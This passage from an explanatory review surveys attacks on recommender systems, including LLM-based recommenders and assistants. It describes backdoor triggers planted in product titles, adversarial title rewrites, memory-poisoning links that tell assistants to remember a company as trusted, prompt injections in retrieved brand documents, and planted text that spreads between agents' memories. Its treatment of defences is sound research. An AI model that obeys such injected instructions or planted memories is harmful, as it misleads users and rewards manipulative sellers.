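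Light-skinned men gained whichever way the attacker skewed the software's errors. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate photos show dark-skinned people, so the system gives them two of the top ten places. If the software misclassifies ten of those photos as light-skinned, the system reserves only one place. If the attacker instead causes light-skinned people to be classified as dark-skinned, some of them take the reserved places. The experiment covered only three queries, and image search isn't personalised, but any recommender that uses data from outsiders to balance groups could have the same weakness.

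### Unfairness as a side effect

A top-ten list has ten places, so every product promoted into it pushes another one out. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the most effective attacks put a book into the top ten for 18.9% of 3,441 simulated customers. That book took up about 650 places, most of which would otherwise have gone to other books. Kim and Woo (2022), in *Discussion about Attacks and Defenses for Fair and Robust Recommendation System Design*, warn that sellers who use fake profiles to promote their own products can make a recommender less fair. An attacker can take places from other sellers without having anything against them or even knowing who they are.

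Defences can also hurt honest people, especially those with unusual tastes. *Detection of opinion spam based on anomalous rating deviation* (2016) proposes treating frequent disagreement with a product's average rating as a strong sign of a spammer, assuming that honest customers mostly agree. If 10% of honest reviews disagreed with the average, and did so at random, about 1.3% of honest people with ten reviews would disagree four or more times. People who dislike what most people like would disagree more often than chance predicts, and each such review would make them look more like spammers. *Detecting and Characterizing Extremist Reviewer Groups in Online Product Reviews* (2020) notes that earlier detectors were similarly more likely to treat people as suspicious if they gave very high or very low ratings than if they gave moderate ones.

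*Are Your Reviewers Being Treated Equally?* (2022) reports that fake-review detectors that analyse the network of reviewers and reviews are more likely to wrongly accuse new reviewers with few posts. Established reviewers can hide a fake review among their genuine ones, which make it look less suspicious. This is a particular problem for shops like Amazon, where sellers recruit real customers with a history of reviews, because the detector may clear the paid reviewer and flag an honest customer who has just joined.

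Defences that change the training instead of accusing anyone can still disadvantage small sellers. Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by disturbing its vectors while it learns. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (2021) found that it can strengthen a recommender's existing bias towards popular items, because the most popular 20% of items receive much larger updates than the rest. A small seller who has already lost sales to a competitor's fake reviews could therefore lose more because of the platform's defence against them.

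## Altered item text and images

Most manipulation of user behaviour requires fake, hijacked or bought accounts. A seller can change a product's title, description or photo without them, because shops expect sellers to write their own listings. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027) point out in *GuardAgent* that merchants usually make these changes through tools the platform provides. A collaborative filter that identifies products only by ID number does not use the listing, so an edit can influence only the shoppers who see it. When a model computes its scores from the text or photo, the seller controls part of the model's input.

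### Small changes to product photos

Researchers studied this problem with photos before language models became common in recommenders. A visual recommender uses an image-recognition network to turn each photo into a vector, and adds a term to the score for how well that vector suits the user's taste. Let $x$ be the target item's photo and $s(u,x)$ the score it gets for user $u$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the photo that solves

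$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_u s(u,\,x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_j|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel value } j$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small enough that people don't notice the difference. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values, and the gradient shows which way to nudge each one. No single nudge matters much, but together they can raise the score considerably while a shopper still sees the same shoe.

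An attacker without access to the gradient can estimate it by trying slightly different photos, or use the gradient of a surrogate model instead. Cohen and colleagues published a black-box attack on visual recommenders in 2021, and later researchers altered the style of the photo or used image generators. A platform that resizes and compresses every upload may erase these edits. The photo also usually determines only part of an item's score, which depends on past purchases as well. Sellers have more influence over an LLM recommender, because its main input is often text.

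### Rewritten titles

Some LLM recommenders use only a product's title as information about it. TALLRec, for example, prompts a language model with the titles of products a user liked to predict, yes or no, whether the user would enjoy another. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked TALLRec and three similar systems using Amazon data on sports goods, beauty products and toys. They changed titles only after training, so the attack is an inference-time manipulation.

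They used four existing tools for fooling programs that classify text. These tools typically find the words in a title that most affect the model's output, try replacements or misspellings, and keep those that raise the target's score. They also tried two cruder methods: adding words of praise and asking GPT-3.5 for a more attractive title. The table shows the share of users to whom RecFormer, one of the four systems, recommended an average target item.

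| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 0.46% | 0.44% |
| Words of praise added | 0.24% | 0.39% | 0.44% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| Punctuation inserted | 1.14% | 1.65% | 1.24% |
| Typos | 1.49% | 2.13% | 1.60% |
| Similar words substituted (TextFooler) | 1.55% | 2.84% | 2.23% |

Replacing three or four words made an item five to six times as visible, while praise either had no effect or reduced its visibility. The changes that affect this model most are apparently not the ones that appeal to people. In a separate comparison on sports goods, the best fake-user attack raised exposure only from 0.289% to 0.299%, while TextFooler raised it to 1.07%.

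The attack is harder to carry out in practice because TextFooler needed roughly 85 to 105 queries per title and relied on the model's numerical output, which shops don't normally show sellers. RecFormer was also harder to manipulate after training on the shop's own data than without that training.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe the edits as subtle, and overall recommendation quality barely changed. A careful shopper might still notice them. In an example from Yang, Xu and colleagues, TextFooler changed "full size" to "full waist" in the text for a guitar, although people might mistake that for a bad translation.

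Small edits don't work on every text-based recommender. *ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests TextFooler and a similar tool on two systems that use a language model only to turn item text into vectors. The systems almost never recommended the target items before the edits, which got them into the top 50 for at most 0.1% of users. The paper suggests this is probably because the later stages of these recommenders are insensitive to minor changes in wording.

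Tools for fooling text classifiers make small edits so that the text seems untouched, but a seller can rewrite a whole description without surprising anyone. Wang, Gao and colleagues therefore designed TextSimu, which makes a listing resemble those of popular products. It finds the 50 popular items most similar to the target, extracts the keywords that recur in their descriptions, and has several language-model agents draft and discuss a new description. The seller needs to know which items are popular and to see some of the resulting recommendations, but doesn't need any fake users.

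### Persuasive phrases

When a general-purpose chatbot makes the recommendations, an attacker may not need to search for the right words. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested the effect of adding phrases that exploit familiar human biases, such as deference to authority or following the crowd. When models judged academic papers, mentioning a prestigious affiliation reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by up to 32.5%. Similar cues also made models less reliable at choosing products, though models reacted differently to marketing phrases about a sale ending soon.

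Adding these phrases requires no technical skill or access to the model. They are in plain view but don't look suspicious, because shoppers see such claims every day. A model can be right to take them into account, since a product that dermatologists helped to develop may be better, but it shouldn't accept the claim without evidence. The accuracy figures don't show how many more customers a seller would reach, because the description can only influence a chatbot that has already found the product.

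### When the model and its instructions are hidden

A platform normally gives its language model a private instruction, or prompt, that explains the recommendation task. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CheatAgent*, studied an attacker who can insert words into this prompt or items into a user's history. The aim is to make recommendations worse in general, so there is no target item whose exposure could rise. CheatAgent first hides each word or item in the input $X$ in turn and measures the effect on the prediction error $L$:

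$$I_i = L(X\text{ with part }i\text{ hidden}) - L(X)$$

A large $I_i$ marks a place where an insertion is likely to do a lot of damage. A second language model then generates candidate insertions, and the attacker adjusts that model's instructions based on how much each candidate harms the recommendations.

CheatAgent was tested on three real-world datasets, with a limit on the number of insertions to keep the edits small. Shoppers would never see a change to the prompt. But a seller can't edit a platform's prompt or other people's histories, and CheatAgent also needs the model's output probabilities. The results therefore better show what someone could do after compromising an app than what a seller could do.

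In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for assuming this kind of access. In their attack, PUDA, the attacker knows neither the model nor the prompt, but sees 20% of the interactions and can make a limited number of queries that return only recommendations. The attacker edits the target item's title and creates fake users numbering 2% of the genuine ones.

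In PUDA, the attacker first guesses the recommender's prompt. A language model is given some users' histories and next choices, and proposes instructions that could have led to those choices. The attacker tests each instruction on a surrogate model, combines the best two, makes random changes to other good ones, and repeats this until the best score stops improving. The attacker also trains the surrogate on the real system's answers to slightly altered histories, then uses it to find items that the system tends to recommend. The titles of these items serve as examples for rewriting the target's title. The surrogate also helps the attacker build plausible histories for the fake users.

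It is hard to find anything wrong with the rewritten titles. Each must stay close to the original in meaning, and for beauty products it must also share most of the original's words. One eyebrow pencil's new title adds that the pencil is long-wearing and gives its weight.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested PUDA on beauty products, books and video games, targeting five of the least popular items in each dataset. On beauty products, the attack used roughly 800 fake accounts and raised the top-10 hit ratio from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. This is nearly a fourfold increase, but only about 12 more people among 40,226 users. For video games, the top-50 hit ratio rose from 0.084% to 0.164%. For books, it rose from zero to 0.066%, but inserting punctuation into the titles did equally well without fake accounts. The experiments show that keeping the prompt secret doesn't fully protect a recommender, but a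 seller would gain very little from the attack.

### Backdoors in titles

An attacker who can influence training can do much more with a title. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) presents BadRec, an attack that plants a backdoor in an LLM recommender. The attacker adds a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, a word or a short sentence, to the titles of a few items. Fake users with random or copied histories then choose those items. Because their histories have nothing in common except this final choice, the model learns to recommend any item with the trigger in its title, whatever the user likes. After training, any seller who knows the trigger can promote an item by putting the trigger in its title.

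Ning, Fan and Li suggest that a dishonest employee might plant a trigger and sell it to merchants. The risk also exists when a small company pays an outside firm to train its model. A seller could also try to plant a trigger by listing products that contain it and having fake customers buy them.

The backdoor attack BadRec was tested on data about films, music and video games. In the main experiments, poisoned examples made up 1% of the training data, and the recommender chose one item from a list of candidates. It picked the item with the trigger in 96% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 7% for a model without the backdoor. Recommendations without a trigger were about as accurate as before. A string of stray characters in a title looks strange, but a single unusual word could easily pass for part of a film or band name.

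The near-perfect success rate applies only when the item is already on the list of candidates. On a large platform, the item would first have to get through retrieval, where the trigger might have no effect if that stage uses a different model.

### Recommenders that generate item codes

Some newer systems have no separate stage for choosing candidates. A generative recommender gives every item a short code, for example three symbols long, and recommends an item by writing out its code one symbol at a time. The platform derives the codes from the items' features, generally so that similar items share their first symbols. If $H$ is the user's history and $c_1, c_2, c_3$ are the symbols, the probability of an item is

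$$P(c_1,c_2,c_3\mid H)=P(c_1\mid H)\;P(c_2\mid H,c_1)\;P(c_3\mid H,c_1,c_2)$$

If these probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the item's probability is 0.1. The system can't calculate this for every item, so after each symbol it keeps only the most probable partial codes, a method called beam search. An item whose first symbol is unlikely may drop out at once, even if the rest of its code would have been likely.

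*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack on this design. The attacker can't edit titles or prompts, and sees only the catalogue and the recommendations that the system returns for histories the attacker chooses. The attacker adds fake histories that end with a popular item (the trigger) followed by the target item. The model learns to write the target's code after the trigger's, so it recommends the target to people who have just looked at the popular item.

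Most of the attack's effect comes from the trigger. When random fake histories ending with the target made up 1% of Amazon data about industrial products, they raised the target's top-ten hit ratio by only 0.1 percentage points. The same share of fake histories with the trigger just before the target raised it by 43.3 points.

AlignPoison improves on this by choosing what comes before the trigger. It gives each possible opening sequence $Q$ a score:

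$$U(Q)=\phi(\text{rank of the trigger after }Q)^{a}\times(\text{popularity of the items in }Q)^{b}$$

The function $\phi$ is larger when the untouched model already ranks the trigger highly after $Q$, and $a$ and $b$ weight the two factors. A good opening therefore leads naturally to the trigger and is one that many real users might follow. The attacker estimates both factors from the system's recommendations and uses better openings more often, without relying on a single one.

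| Dataset | Fake histories | Gain in top-ten hit ratio, AlignPoison | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.5% | 36.7 points | 22.7 points |
| Industrial products | 1% | 52.4 points | 43.9 points |
| Office products | 0.5% | 21.5 points | 15.0 points |
| Office products | 1% | 33.9 points | 33.5 points |
| Short videos | 0.5% | 23.2 points | 11.3 points |
| Short videos | 1% | 23.0 points | 9.8 points |

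These gains apply only to histories that end with the trigger. If 1% of histories do, a gain of 36.7 points among them adds less than 0.4 points across all users. The attack may still suit a seller who wants to reach the customers of one bestseller, and its small overall effect makes it hard to see in aggregate statistics. A standard detector of fake profiles, set to flag 1% of genuine users, caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, which is no better than picking accounts at random. Zhang, Duan and colleagues did not study defences systematically.

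Generative recommenders may also be vulnerable to altered listings. Their item codes depend on the items' features, so a seller might be able to get a code close to a bestseller's by imitating the bestseller's description. AlignPoison doesn't test this.

### Detecting altered text

One defence is to rewrite every title before the recommender reads it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that this gave only partial protection against their edits. Ning, Fan and Li compared rewriting with their own defence, P-Scanner, a language model trained to detect titles that contain something out of place. A second language model generates triggers to train P-Scanner and learns to produce more of the kind that P-Scanner misses. The table shows how often BadRec still succeeded, across three datasets and two ways of placing the trigger.

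| Trigger | No defence | Titles rewritten | P-Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 96–100% | 2–10% | 0–0.1% |
| Single word | 98–100% | 43–86% | 15–52% |
| Sentence | 98–100% | 13–56% | 0–9% |

Warning the recommender about altered titles had almost no effect. P-Scanner worked much better, but an attacker who used a one-word trigger still succeeded up to half the time. P-Scanner also made recommendations worse in most tests without triggers. In the worst case, the share of correct first choices fell from 50% to 41%, presumably because P-Scanner removed titles that contained no trigger. Ning, Fan and Li don't report the false-alarm rate. They trained P-Scanner against changing triggers but didn't test it against an attacker who tries out triggers on the finished scanner and keeps one that gets through.

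Fluent rewrites are harder to detect because they read like ordinary text. RewriteDetection, which Wang, Gao and colleagues designed to counter TextSimu, splits an item's text in two and uses a language model to predict the second part from the first. If the prediction is close to the real second part, a language model may have written the text. The method also compares how the real and predicted versions affect recommendations, to check whether the real text promotes the item unusually strongly. This second check is important because many honest sellers presumably use language models to write their descriptions.

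GuardAgent uses written rules to detect altered titles. In training, it is given an original title and an altered one and must identify which is which. After every three mistakes, a language model compares the cases, looks for cues that GuardAgent missed or misinterpreted, and rewrites the rules. To judge a new listing, GuardAgent applies the latest rules and retrieves the three most similar examples it has processed. It also outputs an explanation that a human reviewer can check.

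Yang, Xu and colleagues trained and tested GuardAgent on six kinds of edit, from typos to complete rewrites by a chatbot. On Amazon musical instruments, it detected 88% of altered titles and wrongly flagged 3% of unaltered ones. On Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, it detected 68% and wrongly flagged 1%. A detector that looks for improbable text, a common defence for chatbots, caught 2% or less. GuardAgent was weakest on substituted words, especially in business names, which can be almost anything.

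The false-alarm rates look low partly because half of the test titles were altered. If 100 of a shop's 10,000 listings were altered, GuardAgent would catch 88 of them at the Amazon rates but also flag 297 unaltered ones, so more than three in four flags would be wrong.

GuardAgent also detected every example of an attack it had not seen in training, with almost no false alarms. The result is encouraging, but the test was probably easy, since the example that Yang, Xu and colleagues print contains an undisguised command to the model surrounded by rows of exclamation marks. They did not test a seller who keeps rewording a title until GuardAgent accepts it. A real seller could do much the same by rewording and resubmitting a listing each time the platform rejects it.

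### Where marketing ends

GuardAgent's instructions define a malicious title as one crafted to promote an item unfairly. The definition needs the word "unfairly" because sellers craft every title to promote something. One of the six attacks in the experiment is to ask a chatbot to make a title more attractive, which is ordinary marketing. PUDA's new title for the eyebrow pencil is arguably an improvement. If the pencil really is long-wearing, shoppers learn something useful, and a recommender that ranks it higher as a result is working correctly.

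Whether an item's text is true is a better test of manipulation than the seller's intent. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested how language models choose between pairs of skincare products, using claims the researchers wrote at three strengths. The mildest claim of authority mentions a dermatologist's input, while the strongest includes a partnership with a university laboratory, a journal publication and an award. A company that had all of these would have good reason to mention them, but one that made them up would be deceiving its customers, whether or not an AI read the listing. The strength of a claim is therefore a poor guide to whether it is manipulative.

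Some manipulation contains no false statement, such as a deliberate misspelling, a trigger word or an invisible change to a photo. One useful test is whether the seller would have made the edit if only people were going to read the listing. A misspelling fails this test, but the test is too strict by itself because it could also rule out the search terms that sellers have long added to titles for algorithms. Terms such as "waterproof" also help people find what they need. A reasonable rule would allow any true wording that tells a shopper something about the product, even if the seller chose it with an algorithm in mind.

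Urgent wording is a harder case because a claim such as "Sale ends tonight" may be true and useful to a shopper, but doesn't help identify the product that suits them best. If it changes a model's choice, the fault lies more with the model than with the seller. A platform could test for this weakness by giving the recommender the same facts in several wordings and checking whether the ranking changes. This test doesn't require the platform to guess anyone's motives, as a search for malicious sellers would, and a false alarm doesn't remove an honest merchant's listing. When a platform does act against individual sellers, Yang, Xu and colleagues recommend that a person review decisions with serious consequences.

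## AI assistants and agents that recommend

A shop can check a product description before publishing it. The operator of a general AI assistant has less control, because the assistant may answer a shopping question using unreviewed web pages written by strangers. Many assistants also keep notes about the user between conversations, so text from a single page can influence answers weeks later.

### From a question to a recommendation

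Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an assistant which accounting software to buy. The assistant turns the question into one or more searches and retrieves pages such as product sites, reviews and forum threads. It adds the text of those pages to the model's input, along with the question, the operator's instructions and anything it has stored about the user. The model then writes an answer, and the assistant may save information from the conversation for next time.

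Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Get the Agents Drunk*, describe the input of a recommender agent as several pieces of text joined end to end:

$$R_u = f\,(P \oplus m_u \oplus M_u \oplus C_u)$$

$R_u$ is the list of recommendations for user $u$, $f$ is the language model and $\oplus$ joins two texts. $P$ is the operator's instructions, $m_u$ is what the agent has stored about the user, $M_u$ describes items the user has already chosen, and $C_u$ describes the candidates. The operator writes only $P$. Sellers write much of $M_u$ and $C_u$, and $m_u$ can mix the user's own statements with text the agent picked up elsewhere. The model receives all of this as a single text, so it can mistake a sentence in a product review for an instruction.

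| Step | Outside text that can enter | How long it can affect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Wording and signs of popularity that help a page rank | As long as the page ranks well |
| Reading | Claims or hidden instructions on the page | Each time the assistant retrieves the page |
| Using memory | "Facts" and preferences stored earlier | Until someone deletes them |
| Exchanging messages with other agents | Whatever those agents have read or stored | As long as any agent keeps passing it on |

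Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what an AI assistant or agent stores for later use. A planted memory can last longer than a fake review because it sits in a user's settings, where the user may never look, but it influences only that one customer.

### Links that tell an assistant what to remember

In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were already trying to get favorable descriptions of themselves into AI assistants' memory. Most major assistants accept links that open the assistant with a question filled in, and some websites use such links for "Summarize with AI" buttons. In the cases the researchers found, the link asked the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company, for example as "a trusted source for citations". A visitor who clicked would get the summary and might not notice the second request.

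The researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and they worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. One sold security products. Most of the examples that Microsoft prints instruct the assistant to treat a website as an authority, but the most aggressive prompts were meant to put a whole sales pitch into its memory. The technique takes little skill because free tools generate the buttons. Promoters of these tools advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", where SEO stands for search-engine optimisation, the practice of making pages rank higher in search results.

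Microsoft counted only attempts. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the request or whether any recommendation changed, and says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The count may understate how common the practice is, because a button that people click on a website doesn't normally show up in email. Microsoft has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells security software, and another to play it down, because it runs an assistant, Copilot.

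It is also unclear how much a stored note would matter. Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical company that commits millions to a cloud provider on an assistant's advice, weeks after its finance chief clicked a summary button. The stored note in that example names the provider as the best one to recommend. Most of the real notes only describe a website as a trusted source, which would probably affect what the assistant cites more than what it tells people to buy. That could still do harm if the website gives medical or financial advice. Some of these sites also have comment sections, and an assistant that treats a whole site as authoritative may give too much weight to strangers' comments.

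Copilot's protections include filters for known injection patterns, a separation between the user's instructions and outside content, and a settings page for viewing and deleting stored memories. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Separating instructions from content is sensible in general but awkward to apply to these links, because they put the request in the user's input box, where it looks like something the user typed. An assistant could treat any text that arrives through a link as outside content, or ask the user before saving anything from it. Microsoft also advises security teams to search for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This should catch the current examples, but a marketer can easily choose other words.

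### Faked popularity

An attacker can also influence an assistant without giving it instructions, by faking the signs of quality that it reads. GitHub, where many programmers publish their code, is an obvious place to do this. Users can star a repository to show approval, or fork it to make a copy to work on, and programmers tend to take both as signs of good code.

*Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) summarises a 13 October 2026 report by the security company Island on 88 malicious repositories. The attackers faked stars, forks and work history but kept the code functional. The campaign also delivered a program that gives attackers remote access to a victim's computer. Island's researchers picked one of the repositories, an unofficial tool for the online-shop service Shopify, and asked ChatGPT for the best options in a fresh session without logging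 in. The malicious repository was among the top recommendations, and Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, also listed it.

According to Neely, Island acknowledges that it can't tell which signal led to the recommendation, or whether the attackers were trying to influence AI at all. The repository's working code and description might have been enough to get it recommended without the fake stars. Testing one repository provides little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that two widely used assistants can send people to malware. A person who asks for "the best options" is likely to check a short list of answers less carefully than a page of search results.

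Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) describes a larger operation with about 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 of them posed as add-ons for AI agents, either "skills", which are packaged instructions, or MCP servers, which connect an agent to tools and data. Public catalogues of AI tools listed these fake add-ons more than 600 times. In the company's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all surfaced malicious repositories without being given a link. Island also measured more than 14 million downloads, but Techzine points out that this figure includes security scanners, automated downloads and repeated requests, so it isn't a count of infected computers.

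In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that fake stars help promote a repository for less than two months and then become a liability. Two months may be long enough to spread malware, though buying stars would be a bad way to build a reputation. An assistant could give more weight to projects that have been popular for years, but the attackers in the October case had also faked their projects' histories.

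### When an injection backfires

Hidden instructions meant to promote a brand can make a language model less likely to recommend it. *The Injection Paradox* (ICML 2026) tested which brands language models recommend after reading retrieved documents. With clean documents, Claude Opus 4.6 placed one brand among its top two choices 54% of the time. When one of the brand's four documents contained a prompt injection, the brand didn't reach the top two in any of 50 trials. That result would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 6%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The effect also spread to the brand's three unaltered documents, and the same pattern appeared across three brands.

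The paper attributes this to safety training. It seems that Claude had learned to treat injected commands as a warning sign, which then counted against everything connected with the brand. The GPT models in the experiment instead recommended the brand more often after the injection.

A rival could exploit the first reaction by planting an injection that appears to promote a competitor. The rival can't edit the competitor's website, but could put the injection in a review, forum comment or comparison page about the competitor's product. Demoting a product this way would be much cheaper than paying for bad reviews. It would also be hard to trace, because the competitor would be the obvious suspect.

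*The Injection Paradox* presents this reverse attack only as a technical possibility. In practice, a rival would need the assistant to retrieve the planted page. The rival would also need to know which assistant customers use, because text that suppresses the competitor on Claude might promote it on a GPT model. Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 4.6, and they may react differently.

A model that obeys the injection rewards the seller who planted it, but if the model penalizes the whole brand, rivals can plant injections to hurt that brand. The best response would be to ignore the command and judge the brand by its other documents. Operators can test for this by adding an injection to one document and checking how far the recommendation rate moves. In this experiment the rate should have stayed near 54%. A test that counted only how often the model obeyed would have missed the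 change and given Claude a perfect score.

### Agents that rewrite one another's memories

A poisoned memory in an ordinary assistant affects one person. In some experimental recommenders, every user and every item has its own language-model agent, and these agents change one another's memories. In AgentCF, the design that several security studies use, a user's agent chooses between two items and explains its choice. The system compares this with what the real person did, and the agents then revise their memories, which consist of ordinary sentences. If $M_u^t$ and $M_i^t$ are the memories of user $u$ and item $i$ at step $t$, and $F$ is the feedback from the comparison, then

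$$(M_u^{t+1},\,M_i^{t+1})=\Phi\,(M_u^t,\,M_i^t,\,F)$$

where $\Phi$ is the language model's rewriting. Researchers call this process collaborative reflection. An item's memory gradually fills with reasons why earlier users liked it, and later users' agents read those reasons. This does in words what collaborative filtering does with numbers, and it lets a false claim travel in the same way as a fake rating.

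Yang and colleagues' DrunkAgent attack changes only the target item's description. The item's agent normally keeps revising this text as it interacts with users, so the seller's wording might fade. The attack therefore combines a promotional passage with text meant to confuse the agent so that it fails to update its memory properly. The attacker develops both texts on a surrogate built around the open model Llama 3, using popular products as the competition, and does not need fake accounts or access to the real system.

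Yang and colleagues report that DrunkAgent beat earlier black-box attacks on several agent recommenders and that existing defences didn't stop it. Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested DrunkAgent for comparison in *Virus Cascade* and got more mixed results. It put the target CD in the top 20 for 38% of users in one simulated system, but had almost no success in two others built on the same language model. The attack's success may therefore depend heavily on how a system uses its agents' memories.

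Hao and colleagues also measured how far phrases planted in one user's memory spread to other users. They ran AgentCF with 100 users from Amazon's CD reviews and one artificial user whose memory contained four rare phrases, and removed the artificial user after one round. By the fifth round, 38% of the genuine users had at least one of the phrases in their memories, compared with 2% in a run without the artificial user. Once a phrase had entered a user's memory, that memory had roughly an 80% chance of containing at least one of the phrases in any later round, even though the agents rewrote their memories each time.

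The next table shows how many users' memories ended up containing language that matched the planted claim. Users at distance 1 shared at least one item with the artificial user, and users at distance 2 were one step further away.

| Distance from the artificial user | Genuine users | Share whose memory matched the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 25 | 25.8% |
| More than 2 | 63 | 6.7% |

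In a control run with the same interactions but no planted claim, the share was zero at every distance, so the claim itself must have spread. The average across all 100 users was about 15%, well below 38%, which suggests that a phrase often got into a memory without the claim behind it. The researchers also wrote directly into an agent's memory, which outsiders can't do.

The full attack, VirusCascade, tries to start the same process from outside. A seller rewrites the target item's description around the reasons people like popular products, and runs a few accounts that interact with popular items and then with the target. The seller takes no further action, but as the agents reflect on these interactions, they can turn the seller's wording into what looks like a genuine preference and pass it on.

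Hao and colleagues tested VirusCascade on three simulated recommenders, each with 100 users and GPT-4o-mini as the language model. The attacker had five accounts, equal to 5% of the number of genuine ones, with at most six interactions each. In the main tests, on CDs and films, VirusCascade put the target in the top 20 for an average of 38.4% of users, while the best alternative in each test averaged 19.9%. VirusCascade's best result was 54.5%.

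These percentages would be much lower in a real shop, where the target would first have to get onto the shortlist. The full CD catalogue has 73,713 items, but each user's agent ranked only 100 candidates. If the target was always among them, a random order would put it in the top 20 for 20% of users, so the average result is about twice what chance would give. This is still a large gain for an obscure product that the model would normally rank near the bottom.

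Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, studied how the connections between agents affect how an attack spreads. They simulated AgentCF with 100 users from the MovieLens data. Each user's agent dealt with one, two or three films per turn, depending on the run. They also varied the catalogue from 200 films down to 50, so that each film linked more users. In the main tests the attacker controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents and could replace their instructions, which is far more power than a seller with five accounts has.

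One attack planted an obscure concept, such as Letterist cinema, and its spread was measured by how many other agents' memories picked it up. Another used a self-copying message that stops agents from doing their work. Both spread quickly at first and then levelled off. The self-copying message reached more agents when each user dealt with two or three films per turn rather than one. With a smaller catalogue, the planted concept contaminated more of the item agents, but catalogue size had no consistent effect on the user agents.

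The same connections can also leak private information. When an attacker's agent tried to extract 13 personal details from users' memories, agents that handled two or three films per turn leaked considerably more than those that handled one. Catalogue size made almost no difference.

An operator could therefore slow some attacks by letting each agent interact with fewer others at a time, although the system might then take longer to learn what people like. Hu and colleagues also adapted defences from other multi-agent systems, several of which use graph neural networks to account for how the agents are connected. They found that earlier results about attacks and defences carried over only partly to recommenders, so an operator shouldn't rely on a defence that has worked only for other kinds of agents, such as those that write software together.

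Both studies used AgentCF, but they suggest different things about how well planted text survives its reflection step. Hu and colleagues note that reflection can partly remove the blocking message, whereas most of the phrases in Hao and colleagues' test survived. This is probably because the agents write down plausible preferences, while an order to stop work has nothing to do with anyone's taste. A filter that looks for strange text would therefore miss the more lasting phrases and catch the blocking message, which is likely to fade anyway.

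### A feed steered by its own likes

Some people now let an AI agent run their social media accounts, including choosing which posts to like. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, show how an attacker could use those likes to take over the agent's feed. They worked with a simplified version of OASIS, a simulated social network that compares each post $p$ with the user's biography $u$ and with the set $L$ of recently liked posts:

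$$s(u,p)=\text{sim}(u,p)\left(1+\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{q\in L}\text{sim}(p,q)\right)$$

Here $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two texts are, with a maximum of 1, and $L$ contains the last five likes. The system takes the 100 posts with the highest scores and shows the agent ten of them at random.

The attacker publishes a chain of posts in five stages. The first stage fits the user's biography closely, and each later stage fits it a little less but resembles the stage before. Suppose the agent has just liked five posts from one stage, each with a similarity of 0.75 to the biography. An ordinary post at the edge of the top 100 has a similarity of 0.8 to the biography. Under the paper's assumptions, its similarity to the liked posts is about $0.8\times0.75=0.6$, so it scores $0.8\times1.6=1.28$. A post from the attacker's next stage has a similarity of 0.7 to the biography but 0.9 to the liked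 posts, so it scores $0.7\times1.9=1.33$ and takes the ordinary post's place.

The chain can't go on for ever. Even a post identical to the liked ones can at most double its score, so its similarity to the biography must be at least

$$\sigma_{\min}=\frac{\sigma_\star}{2-\sigma_\star^2}$$

where $\sigma_\star$ is the similarity of the ordinary post at the edge. For $\sigma_\star=0.8$ the limit is 0.59. The attacker also needs several posts at each stage, because the agent sees only a tenth of the top 100. If five of the attacker's posts are in the top 100, about 42% of feeds contain at least one of them.

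Xing and colleagues ran the simulation for 50 user profiles, with 2,000 ordinary posts and up to 400 rounds of browsing. They tested six language models as the victim, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. The attacker knew the user's biography but not which model the agent used, and published all its posts at once. Some of these posts included cues that tend to sway language models, such as a claim to expertise or a mention that something is trending, to encourage likes. The attack led the system to select the attacker's posts even when they were less similar to the biography than an ordinary post had to be.

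A real network would probably be harder to manipulate. By default the attacker wrote 40 posts for each stage, 200 in total, or one for every ten ordinary posts. The experiment also left out the effects of other users' activity, the age of posts and the number of followers an author has, all of which would bring in competing posts. Tailoring 200 posts to one person takes a lot of effort, even if a language model writes them, so the method makes most sense against an account with many followers.

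A platform can weaken the loop by giving likes less weight. In the example, halving the bonus for resembling liked posts would raise the minimum similarity a post needs to enter the feed from 0.59 to 0.68. But the feed would also respond less to what people actually like.

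## Leaked data, copied models and training on users' devices

Outsiders can use recommendation lists to infer what other people did or to copy the model. Platforms can reduce these risks by publishing less, adding random noise, or leaving the raw data on users' devices and training the model there. All three measures can make recommendations worse, and training on users' devices also gives manipulators another way to attack the system.

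### Purchases inferred from public lists

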